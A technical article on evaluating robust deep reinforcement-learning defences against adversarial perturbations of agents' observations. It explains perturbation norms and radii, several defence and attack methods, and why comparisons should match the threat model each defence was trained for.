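# Matching training and evaluation threat models when comparing robust reinforcement-learning defences

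## Attacks on an agent's observations, and the radius a defence is trained for

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by reward. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action and gets back a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and its return is the total reward over an episode (one game, or one run of a simulated robot). In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and a change to its input too small for a person to notice can change its output completely, a weakness researchers first found in image classifiers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* with the video game Pong, where returns run from −21 to 21. An agent that had won every point lost every point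 when they shifted each pixel by at most one grey level out of 255.

Researchers have since proposed many defences, which are training methods that aim to keep the return high under such attacks. They compare these defences by attacking the trained agents and reporting the remaining return. Any such comparison involves both the perturbation size that each defence was optimised against and the size that the test allows. If the two differ, or if the first varies between methods, the ranking may be a poor measure of how well each method does what it was designed to do. A fair comparison therefore starts from the threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, how often, with what knowledge and for what purpose.

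### The state-adversarial decision process

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Zhang and colleagues (2020) add a perturbation set B(s) for every state s and call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

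1. The environment is in its true state s.
2. The attacker replaces s with some ŝ from B(s).
3. The agent sees only ŝ and draws its action from π(·|ŝ), its policy at the false state.
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from the true state s.

Their example is a car that plans its route from GPS readings. An error in the reading does not move the car, but it may cause the car to steer as if it were at the reported position and hit a wall. In a second setting also called robust reinforcement learning, the robust Markov decision process, the adversary instead changes how the environment behaves (for example, the mass of a robot's limb or the friction of the floor), and the agent always sees the true state. Claims about a defence built for one setting do not extend to the other.

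For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the strongest attacker satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γṼ(s′)].

The false state ŝ is an input only to the policy, while the rewards and transitions depend on the true state s. Zhang and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the actions are the false states and the reward is the agent's reward with its sign flipped. An optimal attacker therefore exists under the same mild conditions that guarantee an optimal policy in the ordinary case. The agent's expected return against this attacker is the worst-case return, the lowest that any attacker within the threat model could force. Researchers can compute it exactly in toy problems but not in realistic ones, so a realistic test runs a particular attack and reports the return the agent still earned.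 Apart from sampling error, the reported return is at least as high as the true worst case.

The agent's side of the problem is harder. The same paper gives an environment of three states in which the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns nothing once an attacker can show it the wrong state, while a policy that acts at random keeps a value of 50 in every state, attacked or not. The paper uses this example to prove that a single best policy need not exist under attack, since raising the value of one state can lower that of another. The example also shows that the choice of policy depends on B, the set of states the attacker can show the agent. The first policy is the right one when B contains only the true state, but the random policy is safer when B contains all three. B is therefore part of the problem's definition, and a comparison of two agents' robustness is incomplete without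 it.

An agent can be vulnerable to these attacks even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) solved a small grid world with a table of values, so there was no approximation error, and then let an attacker report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells. The agent reached its goal easily when undisturbed, but repeatedly walked into a trap under attack. They distinguish this intrinsic weakness of the policy from the fragility of the network that represents it, and the defences below differ in which of the two they mainly address.

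### The ball of radius ε

Almost all the work on perturbed observations defines B(s) by a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change, and a radius ε, which many papers call the attack budget. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ ball. It contains every observation in which no single coordinate has moved by more than ε:

B(s) = {ŝ : maxᵢ |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε}.

The ℓ2 ball instead limits the straight-line distance between the two observations, √Σᵢ(ŝᵢ − sᵢ)² ≤ ε.

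If an observation consists of four sensor readings and ε = 0.1, an attacker who raises all four readings by 0.1 stays within the ℓ∞ ball, because no reading changes by more than 0.1. The straight-line length of that perturbation is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2, twice what the ℓ2 ball of the same radius allows. An attacker limited to the ℓ2 ball could change one reading by 0.1 and leave the rest alone, or change all four by 0.05.

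The gap between an ℓ∞ ball and an ℓ2 ball of the same radius ε widens with the number of coordinates n, since the corners of the ℓ∞ ball lie √n·ε from its centre. In Atari games, a standard test, the agents in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) receive images of 84 × 84 pixels. That gives 7,056 coordinates, so √n is exactly 84, and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, about 0.004, allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to about 0.33. If a paper reports "ε = 0.004" without naming the norm, the figure could therefore describe either of two attackers of very different strength.

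The size of an allowed perturbation depends on the observation's units as well as the norm. Atari experiments usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so 1/255 is one grey level. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose walking robots are the usual test for continuous control, Zhang and colleagues apply the norm to normalised observations. Normalising commonly means subtracting each coordinate's running mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A radius of 0.075 then lets the attacker shift every reading by up to 7.5 per cent of its standard deviation. For a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.4 radians, the limit is 0.03 radians. A velocity with a larger standard deviation could be shifted by a larger physical amount.

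The radius also applies to each step separately. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a constant limit for every step, with no cap on the total. In an episode of a thousand steps, the attacker may use the full radius a thousand times, and small errors in the right places can together make the agent fall.

### Where the radius enters training

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) divides defences against such attacks into those that add a term to the training loss and those that change the experience the agent learns from. Of the four families described below, three belong to the first group and ATLA to the second. All four take the radius as an explicit input.

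**SA regularisation** penalises the largest change in the policy that any perturbation inside the ball can cause. Its basis is a theorem of Zhang and colleagues that bounds the loss of value under the strongest attacker:

maxₛ [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · maxₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)).

D_TV is the total variation distance between the two action distributions, running from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones with no overlap, and α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R|. As a numerical guarantee the bound is weak. With γ = 0.99, α comes to about 19,800 times the largest reward, whereas no value can fall by more than 200 times the largest reward in any case, so the bound only starts to bite when the action distributions differ by less than about 0.01. Its use is as a reason for the penalty. In practice the method replaces total variation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, which bounds it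 and is easier to compute, and trains on

loss = ordinary loss + κ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D_KL(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

where κ sets the weight of the penalty. The inner maximum needs some care, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the starting point ŝ = s. The paper offers two ways round this: a noisy form of gradient ascent, and convex relaxation, a technique that computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's outputs over a whole ball of inputs.

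**RADIAL**, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, also uses guaranteed output limits but applies them to the training loss, which is κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times an adversarial loss. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely in small steps. For PPO, the adversarial loss is an upper bound on the ordinary loss at every perturbed observation in the ball. RADIAL computes this bound by assigning each good action the lowest probability, and each bad action the highest, that a perturbation of size ε could produce.

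For deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate a value for each action and take the highest, RADIAL uses a different term. It penalises overlap between the range of values that the chosen action can take inside the ball and the range of each alternative. The penalty for an alternative is the difference between the two clean values, multiplied by

max(0, upper limit of the alternative − lower limit of the chosen action + half that difference).

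Suppose the chosen action has value 10 and the alternative 8. At a small radius, the lower limit on the first might be 9.7 and the upper limit on the second 8.3. The bracket is then max(0, 8.3 − 9.7 + 1) = 0, so training at this radius would leave the network uncorrected. At a larger radius, the same network might have limits of 8.8 and 9.2, which give a bracket of 1.4 and a penalty of 2.8.

**ATLA**, short for alternating training with learned adversaries, exposes the agent to an attacker during training. Earlier attempts had gone badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of a PPO agent's training steps on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, its clean return (the return with nothing perturbed) fell from about 3,168 to 174. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that the attackers in earlier adversarial training were usually too weak to produce a robust policy, so ATLA trains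 a stronger one alongside the agent. With the agent frozen, the attacker learns by reinforcement learning, earning −r whenever the agent earns r. It outputs a perturbation vector Δ, and the method projects s + Δ back into B(s), whose radius is ε. Then the attacker is held fixed while the agent learns from episodes played under attack, and the two phases alternate. Since the agent never sees the true state during its own phase, past observations carry useful information, and Zhang and colleagues find that a policy network with memory can be more robust than one without. Andam and colleagues estimate that training the second learner roughly doubles the computation.

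**WocaR**, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, aims at the same long-run damage without training an attacker. As Andam and colleagues describe it, the method first works out which actions an attacker could induce at a given state by perturbing the observation within the ball. It then trains an extra network Q̲ to predict the return if the attacker induces the worst of these at every later step, using the target

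y = r + γ · min over inducible actions â of Q̲(s′, â).

A larger ε enlarges the set of inducible actions, so for a given Q̲ the minimum over that set cannot rise. The policy learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value, and a weighted version of the SA penalty penalises policy changes more heavily in states where a wrong action would do the most harm. Unweighted SA regularisation penalises a given change of policy equally in every state, regardless of its long-term consequences.

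Few of these methods work well if training starts at the full radius. An untrained policy reacts strongly to perturbations, so a large radius early on would leave the agent with little useful to learn from. Most implementations therefore raise ε gradually from zero, following an ε schedule. Andam and colleagues train for 2 million steps and reach the full radius after 75 per cent of them, leaving 500,000 steps at the full value. If the rise is linear and the target is 0.15, the agent is training at only 0.075 after 750,000 steps. For Atari, Oikarinen and colleagues start from an agent with 6 million steps of ordinary training, then add 4.5 million steps of RADIAL, raising ε from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million of these.

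Schedules can also differ between implementations of the same method. In Andam and colleagues' version of ATLA, the radius used for the agent's experience follows the schedule, while the attacker trains at the full radius throughout. The original code had no schedule. The training radius therefore has to mean the radius that a defence was actually optimised against by the end of training. A run stopped halfway up the schedule has a smaller training radius than the one set in its configuration file.

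### The attacks

An attack used in a test has its own copy of ε. Five recur in the comparisons of these defences.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the observation in small steps along the gradient of some loss, often one that makes the agent's preferred action less likely. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the result back into it before the next step. It is the standard attack on Atari agents, usually with 10 steps. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that PGD sometimes raises the return, because an attack that only changes the agent's action may push it towards a better one.

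The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches the perturbation ball for the observation that moves the agent's action distribution furthest from the clean one. SA regularisation reduces this same distance during training, so evaluating with MAD somewhat favours that defence.

Robust Sarsa (RS) first learns to estimate the return the fixed agent will get after each action, with a penalty that keeps the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. It then perturbs each observation so that the agent picks an action with a low estimated return.

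SA-RL uses the attacker from ATLA to test agents. It treats the agent as part of the environment and needs to run the agent many times, but it doesn't need the agent's gradients.

PA-AD, an attack by Sun and colleagues, splits that task between two components. The director uses reinforcement learning to learn which direction to push the agent's policy, and the actor computes the perturbation inside the ball that pushes the policy furthest in that direction. This split makes the learning problem smaller. An Atari agent chooses among at most 18 actions, so the director's output is far smaller than an image of several thousand pixels. However, the attack needs full knowledge of the agent's network.

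PGD and MAD treat each step separately, and may keep the agent from its best action at that step. The other three are learned attackers, which must be trained against the agent before they can attack it, and their strength varies with their training settings. They can take later consequences into account, so they can lead the agent towards a trap several steps away.

Attacks limited to the same radius can differ greatly in how much they reduce an agent's return. In the Hopper results of Zhang and colleagues, all at ε = 0.075, an undefended PPO agent earned about 3,168 without interference, 2,915 under random noise, 1,505 under MAD and 779 under Robust Sarsa. One of their agents with SA regularisation earned 3,523 undisturbed, 2,997 under MAD and 1,403 under Robust Sarsa. It still did well above the undefended agent under Robust Sarsa, but testing with MAD alone would have overstated its robustness.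 The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues reports a more damaging attack on two other simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. Robust Sarsa made an undefended agent stop moving, while the learned attacker made it run backwards and collect a large negative return.

### Customary radii

The same few radii recur across the literature. The table gives the ℓ∞ radii that three papers use. A dash means the paper's main experiments don't include that environment. The Atari values are for pixels scaled between 0 and 1.

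| Environment | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Oikarinen and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 1/255 | 1/255 | – |
| HalfCheetah | – | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.05 |

These radii are conventions. Andam and colleagues state that they took the budget commonly used in prior work for each environment, and nothing about a simulated two-legged walker makes 0.05 the correct limit on its sensor errors. The values also vary widely between tasks. For a second algorithm, Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 on Ant and 1.5 on Reacher, a simulated arm, the latter thirty times their radius for Walker2d. A shared convention makes it possible for results from different papers to refer to the same attacker, but only while everyone keeps to it. Oikarinen and colleagues trained on Walker2d at 0.075 instead of the earlier 0.05, saying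 that this gave a better comparison under different attacks. Two agents labelled "robust Walker2d" may therefore have been trained for different radii, one 50% larger than the other.

Two papers that train at the same radius may still test at different ones, because the test radius is set separately. In the software library that Andam and colleagues published with their paper, the sample configuration for training a defended HalfCheetah agent sets the final value of ε to 0.15. The sample configuration for attacking an agent has its own field for ε, also set to 0.15, and the two match only because someone entered the same number in both. A trained policy network accepts any observation, so an attack can run against it at any radius and will always produce a return to report. Oikarinen and colleagues, for instance, trained all their robust Atari agents at 1/255 and reported their returns at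 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255 in one table.

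## Why a collapse beyond the training radius does not refute a defence

Suppose one team trains a Walker2d agent at a radius of 0.05, and the robot falls over when a second team attacks it at 0.1. The second team has shown that the agent can fail at 0.1. But if the first team claimed only that the robot keeps walking while every reading stays within 0.05 of its true value, the experiment did not test that claim.

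### The rule and the reason for it

The rule for such cases comes from research on image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) hold that anyone who attacks a defence should stay within the threat model its designers stated. Their example is a defence meant to withstand ℓ2 perturbations of norm up to 1.5. Fooling it with ℓ∞ perturbations below 0.1 is important and useful research, they write, because it suggests that the system may have limited use in practice, but it "is not a break of the defense" because the designers never claimed robustness to that type of attack.

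A scientific claim must be one that some experiment could contradict, and Carlini and colleagues describe claims without a threat model as either trivially falsifiable or not falsifiable at all. The claim "this agent is robust", with no stated limits, can fail in either way. If it covers every possible attacker, it is false without any test, because an attacker who can replace each camera frame with a blank one will defeat any agent that needs to see. If it covers only "small" perturbations and gives no figure for small, no experiment can contradict it, because its author can dismiss every successful attack as too large. Once the designers state a norm and a radius, everyone can agree in advance on which results would prove them wrong.

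Researchers in reinforcement learning define robustness in the same conditional way. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) defines an agent as robust to perturbations "with magnitude up to ε" if attacks of that size do not significantly reduce its reward, where both ε and the norm are set outside the problem. Under this definition, an agent is robust only with respect to a particular radius and norm.

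The rule limits only what the attacker may change, leaving the attacker free to search for the most damaging change by any method. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any reasonable threat model would allow an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but forbid 1,000. They also advise designers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Judging a defence only within its claimed threat model can still expose weak defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, each under the threat model its designers had claimed. They remark that it is often easy to fool a classifier with invisible changes by ignoring the threat model's limits, but they kept to those limits and still broke six of the nine completely and one partly. Three of the defences fell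 to 0 per cent accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, which they were supposed to withstand; the same collapse at a radius of 0.1 would not have refuted the designers' claims.

### What a return at one radius implies about another

Let V(ε) be the worst-case return of one fixed agent when the attacker has radius ε, and take two radii ε₁ < ε₂. Every false observation within ε₁ of the true state is also within ε₂ of it, so an attacker with the larger radius can copy anything an attacker with the smaller radius does. V(ε) is a minimum over all permitted attackers, and a minimum cannot rise when more attackers join the set. Therefore

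V(ε₂) ≤ V(ε₁) ≤ V(0),

where V(0) is the clean return.

Suppose an agent has a clean return of 4,600 and a worst-case return of 200 at radius 0.1. Its worst-case return at radius 0.05 then lies between 200 and 4,600, so the test adds little to what we already knew about that smaller radius. A worst-case return of 4,000 at radius 0.1 would be far more informative, because the worst-case return at 0.05 would then have to be at least 4,000.

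A sound design can still show a sharp drop in performance just past its intended radius. For example, suppose a robot drives towards a wall and needs 10 metres to stop. It earns 100 points minus one for each metre left between it and the wall when it stops, or nothing if it hits the wall. An attacker can shift its distance reading by up to ε metres in either direction. One version starts braking when the sensor reads 12 metres, and a more cautious version starts at 15. Inflating the reading delays braking and deflating it makes the robot brake earlier, so the worst case for each version can easily be calculated exactly.

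| Largest sensor error ε | Worst-case score, brakes at 12 m | Worst-case score, brakes at 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 98 | 95 |
| 2 m | 96 | 93 |
| 2.5 m | 0 | 92.5 |
| 5 m | 0 | 90 |

If the specification calls for errors of up to 2 metres, the first robot is the better design. It beats the cautious one at every error within the specification, and it crashes at 2.5 metres because its designers did not give up points for a margin the specification didn't require. A comparison run only at 2.5 metres would reverse the ranking, with the first robot scoring 0 and the cautious one 92.5. Trained agents can also give up performance without attack in exchange for robustness. When Andam and colleagues compared six defences on Hopper at a shared radius of 0.075, their own method had the highest return under attack, about 1,569, and the lowest clean return, about 2,600.

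The table also shows a limit of the nesting argument, which applies only to a single fixed agent. Training at a larger radius produces a different agent, which is not guaranteed to do better at the smaller radius. The cautious robot, built for errors of up to 5 metres, does worse at 2 metres than the robot built for errors of up to 2 metres.

Every defence collapses at a large enough radius, because no policy can succeed there. If collapse at any radius refuted a defence, every possible defence would be refuted.

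The argument so far concerns the true worst-case return, but an experiment gives only an upper estimate of it. A low measured return is therefore much stronger evidence against robustness than a high one is for it. If an attack at radius 0.03 cuts an agent's return to 300, the worst-case return is at most about 300 at that radius and at every larger one, so a claim of robustness at 0.05 has failed. If an attack at 0.1 leaves the agent with a return of 4,000, the worst case at 0.1 is at most 4,000 and could still be close to zero. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, in which a defender has to show that no attack succeeds while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

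Even a thorough search for attacks can leave a large gap between the measured return and the worst case. Andam and colleagues used a radius of 0.05 to attack Walker2d agents trained against the PA-AD attacker. The strongest of 600 SA-RL attackers left the agents with a return of about 4,701, while Robust Sarsa left them with about 1,624 at the same radius. A high return at a radius beyond training guarantees a high return at the training radius only if someone has proved that no attack at the larger radius can lower it further, and surviving a weak attack proves little at any radius.

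The nesting argument sometimes allows a comparison across radii. Athalye and colleagues list two classifiers trained on attacked images, one with 47 per cent accuracy at a radius of 0.031 and the other with 15 per cent at 0.015. Every perturbation allowed at 0.015 is also allowed at 0.031, so the second classifier's worst-case accuracy at 0.031 cannot exceed 15 per cent. It therefore did worse than the first, even though it faced a weaker attacker. If the higher score had come at the smaller radius, the two figures would not have been enough to rank the classifiers.

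### Which attacks fall inside the claim

A test is relevant to a claim when the claim covers every perturbation the test uses. If A(s) is the set of false observations the attack may use at state s, and B(s) is the set the defence is meant to withstand, the condition is A(s) ⊆ B(s) for every state. If both sets use the same norm, it is enough to compare their radii, but if the norms differ, comparing the radii alone can be misleading.

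An ℓ2 attack of size 0.05 stays within the threat model of a defence trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. A perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never smaller than its largest component, so the attack can't move any reading by more than 0.05. A collapse under this attack is therefore a robustness failure, even if the designers never mentioned the ℓ2 norm.

A defence designed for an ℓ2 ball does not necessarily cover the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, because the corners of the ℓ∞ ball lie outside the ℓ2 ball. Walker2d has 17 readings, so when both radii are 0.05, each corner is at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.21 from the centre, about four times the defence's radius. The ℓ∞ ball would fit inside the ℓ2 ball only if its radius were at most about 0.012. The norm can vary even within one paper, as *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses ε for the radius of both kinds of ball.

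The condition also applies to the other parts of a threat model. If the designers claim robustness to an attacker who perturbs every step, a test that perturbs a quarter of the steps falls inside the claim. So does a test by an attacker with no access to the network's weights, if the claim covers attackers with that access. Random noise also falls inside the claim if the tester clips it to the ball. Unclipped Gaussian noise can fall outside the ball because it has no upper limit. For example, with 17 readings and a standard deviation of 0.02, at least one reading moves by more than 0.05 on about one step in five.

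An attack allowed to exceed the training radius sometimes stays within it. If an attacker with a radius of 0.1 ruins an agent's return without ever moving a reading by more than 0.05, the result counts against a claim of robustness at 0.05. A tester can identify such cases by recording the perturbations actually applied as well as the limit.

Other attacks lie outside the claim at any radius because they change something other than the agent's observations. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) studies attackers who alter the state in which an episode begins. The agent sees the altered state correctly but has to act from an unfamiliar position. As a baseline, the researchers trained RADIAL agents against observation perturbations of up to 1/255, explaining that no earlier work had addressed perturbations of the environment. This is a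 reasonable way to test whether an existing defence helps with a new problem. However, a poor result for RADIAL would be a stress observation rather than a robustness failure, however small the change to the starting state.

### Where the radius sits in the value-loss bound

The theorem behind SA regularisation has the same limit. Zhang and colleagues show that the strongest attacker can reduce an agent's value by at most a constant α times the largest change in the policy, measured by D_TV, that any false observation in B(s) can cause. This bound depends on the radius only through B(s), which *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) writes as B(s, ε) when it restates the theorem. A larger ε gives the attacker more observations to choose from, so the bound can only stay the same or grow.

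SA regularisation reduces that largest change for the training radius only. A network could keep its actions almost constant inside the ball and change them abruptly just outside without affecting the training loss. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee robustness beyond the training radius. It doesn't predict a collapse there either, because it gives only an upper bound on the performance loss, and the true loss may be much smaller.

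For γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of R, the constant α is 19,802R. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects it to 2R/(1−γ)², which gives 20,000R.

A two-state example bears them out. In the good state, the right action pays R and keeps the agent there, while the wrong action pays −R and sends it to a trap that pays −R for ever. An agent that always chooses correctly has a value of 100R. Now let the attacker show it an observation at which it errs with probability δ. The loss of value is

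2δR / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γδ)].

For δ = 0.00001, this is about 0.1998R. The published constant would cap the loss at 0.1980R, which is too low, and the corrected constant caps it at 0.2000R.

The example also shows why the bound is so loose elsewhere. The bound has to cover environments where one mistake is irreversible and does the greatest possible damage, and it is nearly exact there. In most tasks mistakes do less damage, but the constant is the same. The bound guarantees a loss of no more than 10R, a tenth of the highest possible value, only if D_TV, the attacker's influence on the action distribution, stays below 0.0005 in every state. For a deep Q-network that always takes its highest-valued action, D_TV is 1 in states where the attacker can change the action and 0 in the rest. A single state where the action can change is therefore enough to raise the bound to 20,000R, a hundred times the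 most any agent could lose.

Andam and colleagues also replace the maximum over states with an average over the states that the undisturbed agent visits, which is closer to how SA regularisation works in practice. They derive similar bounds for RADIAL and WocaR, each combining the method's own training term with the SA penalty. All of these bounds take the worst case over attackers inside the same ball of radius ε. The theory for all three defences therefore applies to the radius the designer supplied and gives no separate guarantee for a larger one.

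### Objections to the rule

A defender could abuse the rule by declaring a tiny radius. At ε = 0, every agent keeps its clean return, so a claim of robustness there is always true but uninformative. The rule settles only whether a claim is true, and showing that the claim is worth making takes separate evidence. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify the bounds they place on an attacker, and to model a realistic adversary if the defence is meant for security. A useful first check is to attack an undefended agent at the declared radius. If it also keeps its return, the test gives no evidence that the defence helps. The usual Atari radius passes this check, since a change of one grey level made an undefended Pong agent lose every point.

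Someone deploying an agent may object that real threats matter more than declared ones. Carlini and colleagues largely agree. They call the ℓp threat model "highly limited" and accept that robustness within it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They still defend its use, arguing that a system that fails against these simple perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Korkmaz (2023) goes further in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* and argues for changing the definition of robustness.

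A collapse beyond the training radius can rule out installing an agent, but it does not settle which training method is better. Suppose a company's sensors can be wrong by 0.08, and an agent trained at 0.05 collapses at 0.08. The company should not install that agent, but the collapse is little evidence against the training method, because the method takes the radius as an input and nobody has yet run it with 0.08. A fair comparison would retrain every candidate at 0.08. Some methods may then lose most of their clean return or fail to learn at all, which would count against them at that radius.

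The rule is harder to apply to a defence with no stated radius. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark built on a simulated driving task, includes several defences that filter a trained agent's observations, for example by smoothing them over time or clipping outliers. These filters have no training radius in the sense that RADIAL and ATLA do. The benchmark runs each combination of agent, attack and defence at radii of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, and scores it by the area under the return-versus-radius curve, divided by the clean baseline.

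A common range of radii is a sensible way to compare filters, provided that the range is reported with the scores. The same score would be a poor measure of a defence trained at 0.01, because four-fifths of the range lies beyond that radius and the score would mostly reflect performance the defence was never optimised for. Carlini and colleagues recommend broader tests for methods that are claimed to improve robustness in general, such as rotations, common corruptions and increasing amounts of noise for images. A designer who makes such a claim cannot dismiss all of these tests as out of scope.

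The rule also does not protect a paper that claims robustness beyond its training radius. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in which the perturbation size varies with an estimate of how much return the agent can still earn. It reports that the resulting policies are robust "across a wide range of perturbation magnitudes" and outperform policies trained at a fixed radius. Testing at several radii therefore checks the claim directly, as long as the radii fall within the range the researchers intended.

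RADIAL is a less explicit case. Its Atari agents were trained at a radius of 1/255, but Sun and colleagues describe them as achieving high rewards at both 1/255 and 3/255. Anyone who cites the result at 3/255 as a strength of the method has extended the claim to that radius. A stronger attack that defeats the agents at 3/255 would refute the extended claim, but the claim at 1/255 would still have to be tested separately.

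### Trained for, claimed and needed in use

Much of the disagreement comes from using one number for three different radii: the one the designers used in training, the one up to which they claim the agent is robust, and the one of the errors or attacks it will meet in use. Suppose these are 0.05, 0.07 and 0.08 for a Walker2d agent, all in the same norm and units. The meaning of a large loss of return depends on where the test radius falls relative to these three values.

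| Radius of the attack | What a large loss of return shows |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | The training did not achieve its aim, and the claim is false |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.07 | The claim is false, although nobody optimised the agent for this radius |
| Above 0.07, up to 0.08 | The claim stands, but the agent is unsuitable for this use |
| Above 0.08 | The agent has a limit beyond both the claim and the expected conditions |

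The first two rows describe robustness failures, and the last two describe stress observations. A stress observation in the third row may matter more to the robot's buyer than any result that the claim covers, but it means the buyer needs an agent trained for a larger radius. A failure in the first row means that the method did not provide the robustness it was trained to provide.

The order of the three numbers can vary. A cautious team might train at 0.06 but claim robustness only up to 0.05, to leave a margin for imperfect training. A collapse at 0.055 would then show that the training fell short of its target, but it would not refute the claim. Many papers report a training radius without separately stating how far the protection extends. The fair reading is that they claim robustness only up to that radius, unless they present results at larger radii as evidence for the method.

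## Establishing what each defence was trained for, and what each attack is allowed

To decide whether an attack falls inside a defence's threat model, a reader needs to know which perturbations the designers trained against and which ones the tester allowed. Published results seldom give both in full. For example, a table may show one value of ε above all its columns and leave the norm, units and time span to an appendix or the code. The check below collects these details in a common form for every defence and attack in a comparison.

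### The procedure

1. Identify the exact agents in the comparison, with the version of the environment and the configuration and command that produced each one.
2. Fill in one row for each defence, using the fields in the table below. Start with the paper and its appendices.
3. Check each entry against the configuration and the training code. If they disagree with the paper, enter what the code did and note the difference.
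4. Fill in one row for each attack from the test's own settings, without copying anything from the defence's row.
5. Convert all the radii to the same norm, units and time span.
6. Compare every defence with every attack and record a verdict.

| Field | Where to find it | What a mismatch looks like |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The problem definition; the line of code that applies the perturbation | Training covers changes in friction, and the test uses false sensor readings |
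| Norm | The definition of B(s); the step that moves a perturbation back into the ball | Both papers give ε = 0.05, one for an ℓ∞ ball and one for an ℓ2 ball |
| Radius | The final value of the ε schedule; the attack's own setting | Training ends at 0.05, and the attack uses 0.075 |
| Units | The preprocessing code; the saved normalisation statistics | One grey level is 1 in one program and 0.0039 in the other |
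| Time span of the limit | The definition of the budget, especially any sum over steps | A limit on the whole episode stands beside a limit on each step |
| Share of steps attacked | The attack settings; a log of the perturbations | Training attacks half the steps, and the test attacks all of them |
| Attacker's knowledge and goal | The threat-model paragraph; the loss the attack optimises | Training protects the return, and the test counts visits to a state the attacker chose |
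| Link between successive perturbations | The frame-stacking code; any rule that ties one step's error to the next | Training uses a constant sensor offset, and the test uses a new error at every step |

An attack is *matched* if it may use exactly the perturbations the defence was trained for, *inside* if it may use only some of them, and *outside* if it changes the same thing as the training perturbations but may go beyond them in at least one respect. An attack that changes something else altogether is *different in kind*. Matched and inside attacks both give a matched evaluation.

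### What the attacker changes, and to what end

The word "robust" covers several distinct problems. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts the work by which part of the decision process may vary: the observation, the action, the transition probabilities or the reward. In all four cases the designer looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. An action attack, for example, leaves the agent's observations correct but makes the motor do something other than what the agent chose. *RRLS* (2024) is a set of standard tasks for robustness to uncertain dynamics. An agent can do well on these tasks without having been trained on false sensor readings.

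Xu and colleagues also distinguish between attacks during training and attacks on a trained agent. Their survey lists ATLA and PA-AD as training-time attacks, but Sun and colleagues define PA-AD as a test-time attack on a fixed policy. Both descriptions are defensible, because researchers use these attackers both to train robust agents and to test trained ones. The table entry should record the role the attacker played in the comparison at hand, which may differ from its label in the survey.

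Sun and colleagues assume an attacker that knows the agent's policy but not the environment's dynamics. It can observe states, actions and rewards, and it tries to minimise the agent's return. Other attackers in the survey try to lure the agent into a particular state or simply to change its choice of action. An attack with a different goal can still test the defence's claim if its perturbations come from the same ball and the tester reports the return, because the claim covers every attacker in the ball. But if the tester reports how often the agent entered the attacker's chosen state, the result doesn't test a claim about return, since the agent might enter that state and still collect most of its reward.

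### Finding the radius among the other epsilons

Searching a program for "eps" usually finds several numbers, most of which are not the radius. PPO has a clipping threshold, often 0.2 and written as ε in many papers, that limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. In *ATLA robust RL*, the public code for ATLA, the setting `--adv-clip-eps` is this threshold for the attacker's learning. The same program runs an attack as ordinary ATLA training with the agent's learning rate set to zero, so a log from an attack can look like a log from training.

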